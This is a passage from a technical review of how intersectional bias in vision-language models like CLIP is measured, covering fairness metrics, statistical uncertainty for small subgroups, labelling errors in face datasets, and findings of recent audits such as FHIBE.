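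A simpler measure is the ratio behind the four-fifths rule, which Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, extend to any metric and any number of subgroups:

worst-case ratio = lowest value in any subgroup / highest value in any subgroup

One study measured the false negative rate of a model that predicts whether law graduates passed the bar exam. This rate is the share of passing graduates whom the model predicted would fail. By gender, the rates were 0.6% for women and 1.7% for men, a ratio of 0.36. By race, they were 1.0% for white people and 2.6% for everyone else, a ratio of 0.40. Across eight combinations of race and gender, the rate ranged from 0.24% for Asian women to 6.5% for Black men, a ratio of 0.037. Women had the lower rate overall, but the rate for Black women, 3.9%, was more than twice that for white men.

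This ratio guarantees only that no two subgroups differ by more than the stated factor. Like the ratio of selection rates, it depends on which people the tester counts. For the same predictions, it is 0.94 instead of 0.037 when computed from true positive rates.

The next table shows how these measures treat a small group. It follows an example from Foulds and colleagues, in which 80% of the majority and 10% of a minority receive a favourable label, and only the minority's share of the population changes.

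| Minority's share | Subgroup fairness (lowest γ that passes) | Differential fairness (ε) | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.175 | 2.08 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.063 | 2.08 | 0.125 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 2.08 | 0.125 |

Subgroup fairness makes the same treatment look 25 times better when the minority is 1% of the population. The two ratio measures don't change with the minority's share, but a handful of images can determine their result. If a subgroup has five photographs and none is labelled "doctor", the worst-case ratio is zero and ε is infinite. In OpenAI's audit of CLIP on FairFace, no East Asian face received a non-human label, so one such label in another group would have been enough to make ε infinite.

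Foulds and colleagues deal with this by smoothing, which adds a small number a to every count:

smoothed rate = (images given the outcome + a) / (images in the subgroup + a × number of outcomes)

With a = 1, the five photographs have a smoothed rate of 1/7, or 14%. Comparing them with a subgroup in which the model labels 400 of 1,000 people "doctor" gives an ε of about 1.0, or about 3.0 with a = 0.1. The choice of a has a large effect on ε for tiny groups and almost none for large ones, so testers should report it. Ghosh and colleagues leave very small subgroups to future work and suggest tests of statistical significance.

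These ratios have the same limits as the metric they compare. When computed on selection rates, differential fairness penalizes a perfect classifier if base rates differ, just as demographic parity does. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes an extension to true positive and false positive rates, which a perfect classifier can satisfy. Foulds and colleagues also suggest subtracting the ε of the true labels from the ε of the predictions. The difference measures how much the model adds to the disparity already in the data, with that existing disparity as the baseline.

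### Multicalibration

Some models output a probability instead of a decision. Such a model is calibrated for a group if its probabilities match what happens: of the group's images to which it gives "doctor" a probability of 0.7, 70% show doctors. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, require this of many overlapping groups at once. For every group S in the collection and every probability v that the model outputs,

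| share of true cases among members of S given probability v − v | ≤ α

where α is the tolerance. (Their definition uses each person's underlying probability instead of observed cases, and allows exceptions for a fraction α of each group.)

Suppose a model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.5 for each of 200 women, half of whom are doctors. It is perfectly calibrated for women as a group. But if 80 of the 100 older women are doctors and only 20 of the 100 younger women are, its probability is 30 percentage points too low for the older women and 30 points too high for the younger women. Multicalibration over groups defined by both gender and age would rule this out.

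A model can be made multicalibrated after training by finding a group and a predicted value at which the average is off, shifting those predictions, and repeating until no violations remain. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this barely reduces accuracy, and that large changes to the predictions make them more accurate. Multicalibration also allows base rates to differ between groups. The researchers' example is Tay-Sachs disease, which is more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A model that predicts genetic disorders should reflect that difference, but it should also predict accurately within each population instead of relying on ancestry alone.

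Multicalibration's guarantee covers only groups above a minimum share of the population, which the tester chooses. Halving that share requires about 2.8 times as many labelled examples. The method also assumes the labels are correct, so it can't correct for annotators who call female doctors nurses. For a CLIP-style model, a tester would have to check multicalibration separately for each label set.

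### Crossing people with lighting and image quality

A model can also fail on some people only under certain conditions. *CIFA*, published in August 2026, crosses demographic groups with features of the photograph. On the FairFace and UTKFace datasets, it estimates lighting from an image's brightness and quality from its sharpness, and divides each into low, medium and high. On CelebA, it uses tags such as "blurry", "eyeglasses" and "hat". *CIFA* tests ordinary image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned to tell men from women, but the method would also work on a CLIP-style model's predictions.

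The table shows accuracy in percent for all images and for the worst combination. *CIFA* measures the gap from overall accuracy, while the usual accuracy gap measures it from the best group.

| Model | Dataset | Overall | Worst combination | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | UTKFace | 92.34 | 65.91 | 26.43 |
| ResNet-50 | FairFace | 92.78 | 71.74 | 21.04 |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 98.94 | 91.43 | 7.51 |
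| ViT-B/16 | UTKFace | 93.67 | 74.19 | 19.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | FairFace | 93.04 | 71.43 | 21.61 |
| ViT-B/16 | CelebA | 98.73 | 90.57 | 8.17 |

Photographic conditions alone account for only part of these gaps. For ResNet-50 on UTKFace, accuracy was 86.59% under the worst single condition, bright lighting, and more than 20 points lower for the worst combination.

The gaps are reported to two decimal places, but their size is less certain than that. *CIFA* drops groups below a minimum size without stating the minimum, and it trained each model with only one random seed. An accuracy of 65.91% requires a group of at least 44 images, with 29 classified correctly, and 74.19% could come from 23 correct out of 31. The worst combinations may therefore contain only a few dozen images each, and the lowest of many such scores tends to be low partly by chance.

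*CIFA* also retrained the models with standard remedies and measured the same groups again. For ResNet-50 on UTKFace, a method called Group DRO, which trains hardest on the groups with the highest loss, narrowed the gap most, from 26.43 to 16.68 points. About 2.9 points of that reduction came from a fall in overall accuracy. Giving rare groups more weight in training left a larger gap, 18.51 points, but raised overall accuracy slightly, to 92.70%, and raised worst-group accuracy to 74.19%, compared with 72.73% for Group DRO. No remedy was best for every dataset and model.

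### A law that asks for combined figures

New York City's Local Law 144 applies the same idea to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have been notified. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. The audits must report figures for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, as well as for each separately, so they would reveal a tool that favoured Black men and white women. The department's summary doesn't list a score that a tool must reach.

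The New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement of Local Law 144 was "ineffective", citing inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance and problems in how the city handled complaints (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department committed to adopting most of the audit's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The law was still in effect in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) cited it as part of a wider effort by states and cities to regulate AI in employment.

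### Does parity among subgroups capture intersectionality?

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in the 1980s to describe how racism and sexism together harm Black women in ways that neither explains alone. In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), the philosopher Youjin Kong argues that computer scientists have misread the idea by equating it with statistical parity among subgroups.

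Kong's first objection is that parity deals with combinations of attributes rather than the combinations of oppression that intersectionality is about. If face software fails on Black women, dividing the test set more finely doesn't address why the training images contained so few of them. She traces this shortage to who collects the images, who works at technology companies, and what both groups consider a typical face.

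The second objection is a dilemma about where to stop dividing people into groups. Testers could add attributes such as age, disability, first language and visa status to race and gender until each group is a single person, but parity would then no longer measure anything about women of color in particular. If they stop earlier, they have to choose which groups count, and Kong thinks any such choice could be called gerrymandering. She especially criticizes leaving out groups because they are too small to measure, since oppression may be the reason a dataset contains so few of their members.

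Third, she argues that equal rates can be unfair. If 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy program, admitting a third of each group means admitting 10 men and 1 woman, which reproduces the field's existing makeup. Kong thinks fairness might require admitting two or all three of the women. Some harms don't involve distributing anything, such as when a search for "black girls" returns pornography. She contrasts "weak" fairness, which corrects an algorithm's disparities after the fact, with "strong" fairness, which uses algorithms to challenge oppression.

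These objections count against parity as a definition of fairness much more than against subgroup scores as a way to find failures. Kong herself relies on the Gender Shades error rates to show that the products failed Black women, and she calls parity among subgroups a step forward, though an insufficient one. Anyone who wants to redesign how a company collects its data still has to know whom the current model fails and, afterwards, whether the redesign worked.

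The dilemma is less severe for a tester than for someone trying to define fairness, because a tester needs only good reasons for starting with some groups, not a complete list of them. A history of oppression is such a reason, so Kong's first objection helps answer her second. Foulds and colleagues designed one formal measure, differential fairness, to avoid neglecting small groups. They defend parity on grounds close to Kong's, arguing that differences in measured merit between groups often result from unfair treatment, so a fair system shouldn't simply reproduce them.

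The third objection depends on the task. Places in a graduate program are scarce, so admitting more people from one group can mean admitting fewer from another. But a model can recognize older Black women more accurately without recognizing anyone else less accurately. The objection is stronger for image searches meant to return a diverse set of people, and for insulting labels, which parity doesn't make acceptable.

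Kong cites the writer Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary trans person whose body set off airport scanners whichever button the operator pressed, because the machine offered only "male" and "female". A tester can't compute a false alarm rate for nonbinary travellers with any formula if nobody has recorded who they are. Gender Shades has the same gap. Buolamwini and Gebru note that the products' two gender labels leave out transgender identities, but they had to use the same two labels to score the products.

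## How far can the score of a small group be trusted?

A group's score comes from a sample of photographs, and a different sample would give a different score. The smaller the sample, the bigger the difference is likely to be. The score also depends on someone putting the right people in the group. Combining attributes makes both problems worse because it leaves fewer images in each group.

### The margin of error

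FairFace sorts faces into seven race categories, two genders and nine age bands, which make 126 combinations. Its validation set, the part meant for testing, has just under 11,000 images, or about 87 per combination on average, and some combinations have far fewer.

The standard error measures how much a score varies from sample to sample. For an accuracy it is

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of images)

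With an accuracy of 90% and 87 images, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, or 6.3 points either way. A model that scores 90% on one of these combinations could have a true accuracy of 84% or 96% for such people, and this range is its 95% confidence interval. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many images. A margin of 2 points would take about 860 images per combination, or roughly 109,000 in all, about as many as FairFace contains.

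The simple formula fails for very small groups. If a model labels 10 out of 10 images correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. The Wilson score interval avoids this by including every true accuracy that could plausibly have produced the observed result. For 10 out of 10, it runs from 72% to 100%. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for testing medical image classifiers by group, uses this interval by default for accuracy.

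Some published results look much weaker with a confidence interval, while others remain convincing. If the worst combination in *CIFA* was 29 correct out of 44, the Wilson interval is 51% to 78%. In *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's product had an error rate of 20.8% on 271 darker-skinned women, with an interval of about 16% to 26%. It made no errors on lighter-skinned men, so chance can't explain the gap between the two groups.

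These intervals assume that every image is an independent observation, which is untrue when a dataset has many pictures of the same person. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) show the effect of this assumption by reanalyzing errors that commercial speech recognition systems made on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found strong evidence that particular combinations of race and gender had error rates that the separate effects of race and gender did not explain. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, that evidence disappeared, but the separate effects remained.

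CelebA has about 20 images per person, so a confidence interval that treats its 180 images of blond men as 180 different people is probably too narrow. FairFace mostly avoids this problem because it generally has one photograph per person. When a developer trains a model further, the gaps between groups can also change from one training run to the next on the same data, as they do with FairCLIP, a fairness method for medical images.

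### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Even if each group's score is right on average, the accuracy gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups is too large on average. The highest score is often too high because of chance in which examples were sampled, and the lowest score is often too low for the same reason. Both errors widen the gap.

Suppose a model is exactly 90% accurate for all 14 combinations of race and gender in FairFace, with about 780 test images for each. Each group's measured accuracy then has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 780), or 1.07 percentage points. Among 14 random draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are on average 3.41 standard deviations apart. The expected gap between the highest and lowest measured accuracies is therefore 1.07 × 3.41 = 3.7 points, even though the model is equally accurate for every group.

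The table repeats the calculation for other ways of dividing the same images, assuming groups of equal size.

| Grouping | Groups | Images in each | Standard error (points) | Average spread, in standard errors | Expected gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 5,480 | 0.41 | 1.13 | 0.5 |
| Race | 7 | 1,560 | 0.76 | 2.70 | 2.1 |
| Race and gender | 14 | 780 | 1.07 | 3.41 | 3.7 |
| Race, gender and age | 126 | 87 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 17 |

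A model with no fairness problem would also show a gap of 0.5 points by gender and 17 points by race, gender and age, so these figures alone don't establish that a model's problem lies in combinations of these attributes.

In OpenAI's test of gender recognition on FairFace, accuracy differed by 3 points between the best and worst of the same 14 combinations. With 97% accuracy and 780 images per combination, chance alone would produce a gap of about 2.1 points. The true gap is probably above zero but smaller than 3 points.

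In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six common ways of summarizing differences between groups, including the largest gap, the ratio of highest to lowest, and the variance. In simulations that divided 5,000 people equally into 5 to 150 groups, all six measures overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. A company comparing a text classifier's results across 15 age groups and 40 languages could therefore decide that language was the bigger problem when the true differences were the same. It might then retrain the model to fix a disparity that doesn't exist and make it less accurate for everyone.

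### Correcting for chance

The upward bias of the largest gap has no simple formula, but the bias of the variance does:

expected variance of the measured scores = variance of the true scores + average squared standard error

Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the average squared standard error from the measured variance, and treat a negative result as zero. The 14 accuracies in the OpenAI figures have a variance of 0.86 (in squared percentage points). With 780 images each, their average squared standard error is about 0.37, which leaves 0.49. The standard deviation of the true accuracies is then about 0.70 points, down from 0.93 before the correction.

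A tester also needs an interval for the corrected figure, usually computed with the bootstrap. The tester draws a new sample from each group's existing images, with repeats allowed, recomputes the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. The method assumes that the sample resembles the population it came from. It doesn't help when the model is correct on all 10 images in a group, since every resample will also score 10 out of 10.

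Lum and colleagues found that bootstrapping makes even the corrected variance too high, because resampling also adds sampling noise. In their simulations with 100 groups that all had the same true accuracy, none of the 95% intervals contained the true variance, which was zero. When the true accuracies differed, the intervals for the corrected variance contained the true value 60% to 68% of the time. They propose a "double-corrected" estimate, which subtracts almost twice the usual amount from the variance of each resample. Its intervals contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of the simulations.

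The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict which people in the 1994 US census earned over $50,000, and compared its true positive rates across 5 racial groups and 8 age groups. For both attributes, the uncorrected intervals for the variance excluded zero, which would normally count as proof of a disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

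Like other methods, this one assumes independent images and a reasonable estimate of each standard error, and that estimate is too low for a tiny group that happens to score 100%. It also gives a single number for all the groups, so it doesn't show which ones the model serves badly. Lum and colleagues warn that a small measured disparity doesn't guarantee a fair system.

### Leaving groups out, or testing them one by one

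Many testers set a minimum group size and leave out smaller groups. Herlihy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients, which included 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, but only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender, 8 had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. Testers tend to drop such groups or merge them into a category like "other", so the people an intersectional test is supposed to protect are the most likely to lack a score of their own.

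A milder option is to merge neighboring categories. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) combines FairFace's nine age bands into five. This reduces the number of combinations from 126 to 70 and the margin of error at 90% accuracy from about 6.3 points to 4.7, but babies then share a score with nine-year-olds, and people of 60 with people of 90.

Another approach keeps every group but tests whether the difference between its score and everyone else's could be due to chance. Testing 126 groups at the usual 5% level would produce about six false alarms if the model treated everyone equally. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of tests grows. The most extreme of 126 results needs a p-value below 0.05 / 126, or about 0.04%. To meet that threshold, a group of 87 images would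 have to score about 11 points below an expected 90%, so the correction misses many moderate failures.

The meaning of a significant difference also depends on which groups are compared. *meval* compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over and leaves out young men and older women, so a difference could come from gender, age or the combination of the two.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, compare a group's selection rate with everyone else's, using a method that depends on the group's size. If all four counts (selected and not selected, inside and outside the group) are at least 30, the test uses a standard interval based on the bell curve. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which updates a starting assumption about the likely rates with the data. The default assumption treats all combinations of rates as equally likely, which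 has the same effect on a group's estimated rate as adding 1 to each count in the smoothing formula of Foulds and colleagues. For a tiny group, the result again depends heavily on the starting assumption.

Ferrara and colleagues also worked out what they call a resolution limit, the group size below which even the most extreme result doesn't count as evidence. If a model labels 10% of people as doctors, a group needs at least 35 members, none of them labelled doctors, to show that the model disadvantages it. With 35 people chosen at random, there is a 2.5% chance (0.9^35) that none has the label, and 2.5% is the cut-off in one direction for a test at the 5% level. If the model labels half of people as doctors, a group of 10 is enough, provided that at least 9 of them don't get the label.

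A fairness score built on such tests has the same limit. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure that counts a group's disparity only if its confidence interval excludes zero, which keeps noise from inflating the total. But a group too small to reach significance also adds nothing, even if its true disparity is large, so the score should appear next to a list of the groups that were too small to judge. Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation in false negative rates among the 32 groups of patients, and attributed this to small samples rather than equal rates.

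### Borrowing strength from similar groups

Herlihy and colleagues' own method uses the results for larger groups to improve the estimates for smaller ones. It models each group's score as a sum:

estimated score = overall level + adjustment for race + adjustment for gender + adjustment for age + adjustment for this exact combination

The method fits adjustments to the measured scores, giving large groups more weight, and penalizes the total size of the adjustments, a technique called lasso regression. Without a penalty, the method returns the measured scores, while a very large penalty gives every group the same score. The researchers choose a penalty in between by checking which value best predicts held-out data. They can also add other explanations for poor results, such as patients' earlier hospital visits.

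To test it, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so they knew every group's true score, and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Their estimates were much closer to the true scores than scores computed separately for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true score about as often as they should. Two older methods that pull extreme scores toward the average did about as well.

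All these methods assume that the groups resemble one another. This is a serious limitation when the tester is looking for a group that the model treats unlike any other. One of the older methods, empirical Bayes, has a formula that shows the effect:

estimate = average + w × (measured score − average)

w = V / (V + squared standard error)

V is the variance of the true scores across groups. Suppose the average accuracy is 90%, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a model scores 70% on a group of 20 images. If the standard error is about 6.7 points, the weight w on the group's own score is 0.36 and the estimate is 83%. With 500 images, w would be 0.93 and the estimate 71%. For most groups of 20 that score 70%, 83% is a better guess of the true accuracy than 70%. But if the model's true accuracy on this group is 70%, the estimate understates the group's shortfall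 from the average by almost two-thirds.

In Gender Shades, error rates for darker-skinned women were far above what skin type and gender predicted separately. A regression can allow for this by adjusting for the exact combination of attributes, but the penalty shrinks that adjustment when the group is small. A tester who publishes regression estimates should therefore also publish the raw counts. Herlihy and colleagues tried their regression method on hospital and speech data, and recommend checking it again before using it in a different field.

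### Who decided which group a person belongs to?

More images would solve the sampling problem but wouldn't correct the labels that sort people into groups. The table compares four datasets that testers use with CLIP-style models.

| Dataset | Size | Gender | Age | Race or skin tone | Who assigned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 108,501 faces | 2 categories | 9 bands | 7 race categories | Three crowd workers per face, then a check against a trained model |
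| UTKFace | About 23,700 faces | 2 categories | In years, 0 to 116 | 5 ethnic groups | Captions and software, at least in part |
| CelebA | 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities | 2 categories | Young or not | None | A labelling company, by an unpublished method |
| FACET | 32,000 photographs of 50,000 people | 2 categories, "non-binary" and "unknown" | 3 groups and "unknown" | 10 skin tones and "unknown" | Trained annotators in six countries |

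*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) labeled each face with the answer that at least two of the three workers gave. If all three gave different answers, three more workers labeled the image, and if they also failed to agree, the researchers discarded it. The researchers then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the faces where its prediction differed from the label. This process probably removed many mistakes, but it also removed faces that people find hard to categorize, so a model may do better on FairFace than on the public.

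*Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (2017), which introduced UTKFace, also describes a smaller training set. The age and gender labels for that set's web-search images came from captions or from a program that estimates age. UTKFace is unbalanced as well. *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) counts 10,078 images of White people and 1,692 in the catch-all group "Others".

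Meta's *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful about its labels. Three annotators judged each person's skin tone, since an annotator's own skin tone can affect how they see other people's. Annotators could also answer that they couldn't tell, and did so for the skin tone of 37% of the people. Gustafson and colleagues left out race because they don't consider it visually salient and because misclassification can cause distress.

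All these are perceived labels, whereas self-reported labels record how people describe themselves. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) says that testers should use gender identity only when people can report it themselves, and gives its annotators the labels "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" and "unknown" instead. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) writes "black-annotated" instead of "Black" as a reminder that annotators assigned FairFace's labels.

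Whether perceived or self-reported labels are better depends on the question. Perceived race is a reasonable choice for testing whether a model gives insulting labels to people who look Black to most viewers, since people also discriminate by appearance. But perceived gender works badly for testing whether a model recognizes transgender women as women, because the test counts the model's answer as correct if the annotator and the model both call a woman a man. Few image datasets have self-reported labels, though the recent FHIBE benchmark does.

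Categories can also leave people out. FairFace, UTKFace and CelebA have no category for non-binary people. FACET has one, but its annotators applied it to only 95 people, an average of fewer than two for each of the dataset's 52 classes, so a score for non-binary people in any single class would be meaningless. Kärkkäinen and Joo began with the US census categories and dropped Native Americans, Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders because they found so few images of them.

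### Does "White" mean the same thing in every dataset?

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, studied four face datasets, including FairFace, that share the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. They trained a classifier on each dataset's labels and measured how well the classifiers agreed on the same faces using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Averaged over the datasets, kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. The lowest figure in any single dataset was 0.44, for the White faces in FairFace.

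The classifiers also agreed far more about some ethnic groups than others. Kappa was 0.96 for Koreans and 0.94 for Icelanders, but 0.58 for Ethiopians, 0.47 for Filipinos and 0.35 for the Baloch, who live mainly in Pakistan and Iran. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets encode stereotypes of each race. These figures are rough because they come from only 27 to 49 faces per group, but the differences are large.

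The classifiers might have disagreed because each was trained on different faces, even if all the annotators followed the same rules. Khan and Fu tested this by splitting each dataset into three parts and training a classifier on each. Classifiers trained on the same dataset agreed only modestly more than those trained on different datasets, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.55 respectively on FairFace faces. Differences in labelling are therefore probably only part of the explanation.

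A model's accuracy for "White" people in FairFace and in UTKFace may therefore be measured on noticeably different sets of people. FairFace lists Filipinos as Southeast Asian, but Khan and Fu's four-category scheme groups them with Koreans, so a good average for "East Asian" may also hide a failure on Filipinos.

### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose that a share e of the people labelled as group 1 really belong to group 2, and a share f of those labelled as group 2 belong to group 1. If the mislabelled people are typical of the group they really belong to, then

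measured gap = (1 − e − f) × true gap

Random labelling errors therefore make a gap look smaller. The effect is strongest for a small group next to a large one. Suppose a test has 200 older women and 2,000 younger women, and the annotators put 5% of each in the wrong group. The group labelled "older" then has 190 older women and 100 younger ones, so 34% of its members are mislabelled (e = 34%). If the model's true accuracy is 60% for older women and 95% for younger women, its measured accuracy will be 72% and 95%. The measured gap is then 23 points, while the true gap is 35.

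A tester can estimate e and f by checking a few hundred labels by hand, then correct the measured gap by dividing it by (1 − e − f), here 0.65. The division also multiplies the margin of error by about 1.5. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) applies a similar correction during training, so that a developer who has only the faulty labels can aim for fairness on the true groups.

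Labeling errors can also create a false gap when the model has to predict the group label itself. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people checked a sample of CelebA's tags and judged that the tag was wrong for 4.2% of the images tagged male and 0.18% of those tagged not male. A model that recognized gender perfectly would score 95.8% on the first set and 99.8% on the second, a 4-point gap caused entirely by wrong tags. The real effect may be smaller, since *CIFA*'s classifier matched 98.94% of CelebA's gender tags.

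Age is harder to judge than gender. When Wu and colleagues asked two annotators to tag 1,000 CelebA images independently, the annotators disagreed about gender for 23 images and about whether the person was young for 169. CelebA's own "Young" tags were contradictory for 190 of 5,068 pairs of near-identical pictures of the same face.

Wrong tags could explain some of CLIP's earlier failure on old women in CelebA, where it was right for only 25.78% of them, but nowhere near all of it. The test set has about 10,300 women tagged young and 1,916 tagged old. If annotators had wrongly tagged 3% of the young women as old, those women would make up about a sixth of the "old" group, and a perfect model would score only about 84%.

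### When CLIP assigns the groups

Labelling by hand is slow, so many testers use a model, often CLIP, to infer gender or race. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked this practice on 6,000 pictures made by three image generators. Two people labelled each picture, and the researchers compared their labels with those of seven automatic methods. CLIP was the most accurate at telling men from women when the person was clearly visible. But it also assigned a gender to the 12.48% of pictures that showed no person, several people, or someone whose gender the annotators couldn't judge. As a result, its estimate of how unevenly the generators depicted men and women was about seven times as far from the human figure as that of a classifier trained on FairFace.

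One variant keeps only the pictures that CLIP assigns a gender with at least 90% confidence. It discarded 80.9% of the clear pictures and overstated one generator's bias by 26.95%. Part of the overstatement may come from the upward bias described above. The bias score is the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women for each prompt, divided by the total. A perfectly balanced generator would score 0.18 on average with 20 pictures per prompt, but 0.38 with only 4. Lyu and colleagues came within 0.47% to 1.23% of the human estimate by using a face detector to remove unsuitable pictures before CLIP classified the rest.

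A further problem arises if the model under test is also CLIP. If CLIP assigns the gender labels and is then tested on how well it recognizes women, it will score 100%. The distortion is less obvious with other labels. Suppose CLIP labels 100 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women "nurse", a demographic parity gap of 20 points. If its image vectors place nurses close to women, it may also mistake 20 of the male nurses for women. The tester would then count 320 nurses among 1,020 women and 80 among 980 men, a gap of 23 points. The errors widen the gap because they aren't random but fall on male nurses, and dividing by (1 − e − f) would widen it further.

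A second labeller with different weaknesses gives some protection against labelling mistakes. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses CLIP's scores for race and gender to train an image generator to show a wider range of people. The researchers checked those scores against FairFace's labels, and evaluated the generator with CLIP, a FairFace classifier and a generative vision-language model. These comparisons can expose mistakes peculiar to CLIP, but not mistakes that all three models learned from similar web images, and they can't identify the non-binary people whom the two gender categories leave out. A tester therefore still needs people to label at least a sample of the images.

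## What have recent audits of vision-language models found?

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) lets testers score models against labels that people gave themselves. Sony AI paid people, through outside vendors, to submit pictures of themselves. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants consented to this use, can withdraw their pictures at any time, and reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone.

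Consent and fair pay made the dataset small and expensive. The images cost nearly $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000. Payment also attracted fraud, and Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because they suspected the sender was not the person shown. They then searched by hand for 400 of the remaining people, found pictures of 14 of them online, and removed those too. The self-reported labels may therefore be wrong for a few percent of the people.

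Crossing pronouns, age group, ancestry and skin tone splits the images into 1,234 groups, with a median of 9 images per group. Participants supplied about six images on average, so a typical group may contain only one or two people.

### CLIP and BLIP-2 on FHIBE

Xiang and colleagues gave OpenAI's original CLIP 16 prompts about gender, some of which left the gender unspecified. CLIP chose an unspecified prompt for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she", a demographic parity gap of 31 percentage points for the unspecified label. Xiang and colleagues interpret this as CLIP treating men as the default. CLIP also misgendered people more often when their hairstyle didn't fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair.

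A second test examined whether CLIP's classification of a scene depends on who is in it. CLIP classified the photographs as indoor or outdoor, first unaltered and then with the people blacked out. Removing the people made CLIP more accurate on indoor scenes and less accurate on outdoor ones. CLIP therefore seems to treat a person as evidence that a scene is outdoors, and the effect was strongest for people of African ancestry. This is good evidence because the test compares each photograph with an altered copy of itself. CLIP also predicted rural settings more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, but that result is harder to interpret because participants in some regions may have taken more of their pictures in the countryside.

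Xiang and colleagues tested BLIP-2, a generative model from 2023, on the same images. Its error rate on pronouns was five times as high for people who use "she" as for those who use "he". When asked for a person's occupation, it sometimes answered "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief". When asked what crime the person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin, and people who use "he". Xiang and colleagues had picked the prompts that drew the most non-empty answers, so the rates don't show how often BLIP-2 would decline an ordinary question.

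The largest intersectional gaps in the paper come from specialised models that do jobs such as finding faces or estimating poses. Xiang and colleagues scored the gap between two groups as

disparity = 1 − (median score of the worst group / median score of the best group)

The audit compared only groups of at least ten people and kept only differences that passed a significance test corrected for the number of comparisons. Groups defined by all four attributes had the largest disparities, although the largest of many gaps tends to be an overestimate even after such a correction. The worst group also varied by model. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on people of African ancestry who use the pronoun "he" and have fairly light skin (Fitzpatrick type II). MTCNN, another face detector, did worst on people of European ancestry who use "he" and have type IV skin, and best on people of African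 ancestry who use "she" and have type II skin.

Xiang and colleagues examined CLIP's results by pronoun and hairstyle together, and by ancestry and scene together. They report no CLIP results for groups such as older women of African ancestry.

### Failures on objects

A CLIP-style model can work less well for some people even when the task isn't to describe them. *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (Hall, Gustafson and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models recognise objects in pictures that also contain a man or a woman. It covered CLIP and two models that use it: Detic, which draws boxes around objects, and LSeg, which labels every pixel. The main test used 25,215 images and 408 kinds of object.

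For each object, Hall and colleagues compared average precision, which is high when the images containing the object rank near the top. All three models had sizeable gaps for many objects. Neckties, for example, were easier to recognise in pictures of men. To see whether the gaps depended on the images, they repeated the test on a second dataset, COCO. For CLIP, 20 objects had a gap of more than 5 points in the same direction on both datasets. Some of these gaps may come from the metric, since average precision depends on the base rate.

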